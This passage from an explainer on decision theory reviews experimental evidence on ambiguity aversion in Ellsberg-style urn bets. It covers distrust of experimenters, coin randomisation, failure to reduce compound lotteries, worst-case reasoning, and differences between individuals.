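These experiments made it hard to rig the bets, which makes distrust of the experimenter a less likely reason for avoiding the unknown urn. Subjects could pick their own colour, and in the study by Bleichrodt and colleagues, other participants decided how many cards were blue without knowing how this would affect anyone's pay. A third of subjects were still ambiguity averse. In the Rotterdam control group, half chose the known bag even though they had picked the colour and the unknown bag paid more.

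Distrust of the bag can't explain why so many people refused the coin, unless they distrusted the coin as well. Someone very suspicious might think that the experimenters had guessed the popular colour, and 32 of the 42 subjects in that control group who bet on the unknown bag did choose blue. But a coin is the best protection against an opponent who can guess one's choice, so this suspicion should make people want the coin more. The experimenters tried to prevent distrust of the coin, for example by having a subject supply or toss it.

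A better explanation for refusing the coin is that people don't work out its overall odds. A compound lottery is a lottery whose prizes are lotteries, and reducing it means calculating the chance of each final prize. Kuzmics and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by Halevy in which many people who made Ellsberg's choices also failed to reduce compound lotteries, though Abdellaoui and others found a much weaker link in 2015. The video about the columns does this calculation for the viewer, and two-thirds of the students who watched only that video chose the coin. The video's effect fits this explanation well, but 29% of those students still bet on white. Some of them may have judged the coin by the rows, which is a different way of valuing it rather than an arithmetic mistake.

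Worst-case reasoning doesn't explain all avoidance of unknown urns. Kuzmics and colleagues describe an experiment by Jabarian and Lazarus in which subjects win if two draws from the same urn, with the first ball put back, match in colour. An urn with a share p of red balls gives a match with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.5 if p is 0.5 and higher for every other p, so the unknown urn can't be worse than the known urn, which has equal numbers of each colour. An MEU agent would therefore have no reason to choose the known urn, whatever its set of priors. Many subjects still chose it. They learned from follow-up questions why this was a mistake, but didn't apply the lesson when they faced the original choice.

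The appeal of worst-case choice on reflection may also depend on which arguments people hear, and from whom. Kuzmics and colleagues cite several studies in which discussing a problem in a group, or choosing in front of others, made people more neutral toward ambiguity. In their own experiment, students without the coin option bet on white less often after watching the video about the columns, but not after watching both videos.

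More recent evidence also suggests that departures from expected utility differ a lot from person to person. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested whether subjects' choices fit the full set of axioms behind expected utility, both under risk (known odds) and under uncertainty (unknown odds). On average, choices were as consistent with expected utility under uncertainty as under risk. Under uncertainty, however, there was more behavior left for other models to explain, and each model's fit varied considerably between subjects. An average can therefore hide a minority with a stable aversion to ambiguity, and only people in that minority could have the strict preference for a coin that MEU predicts.
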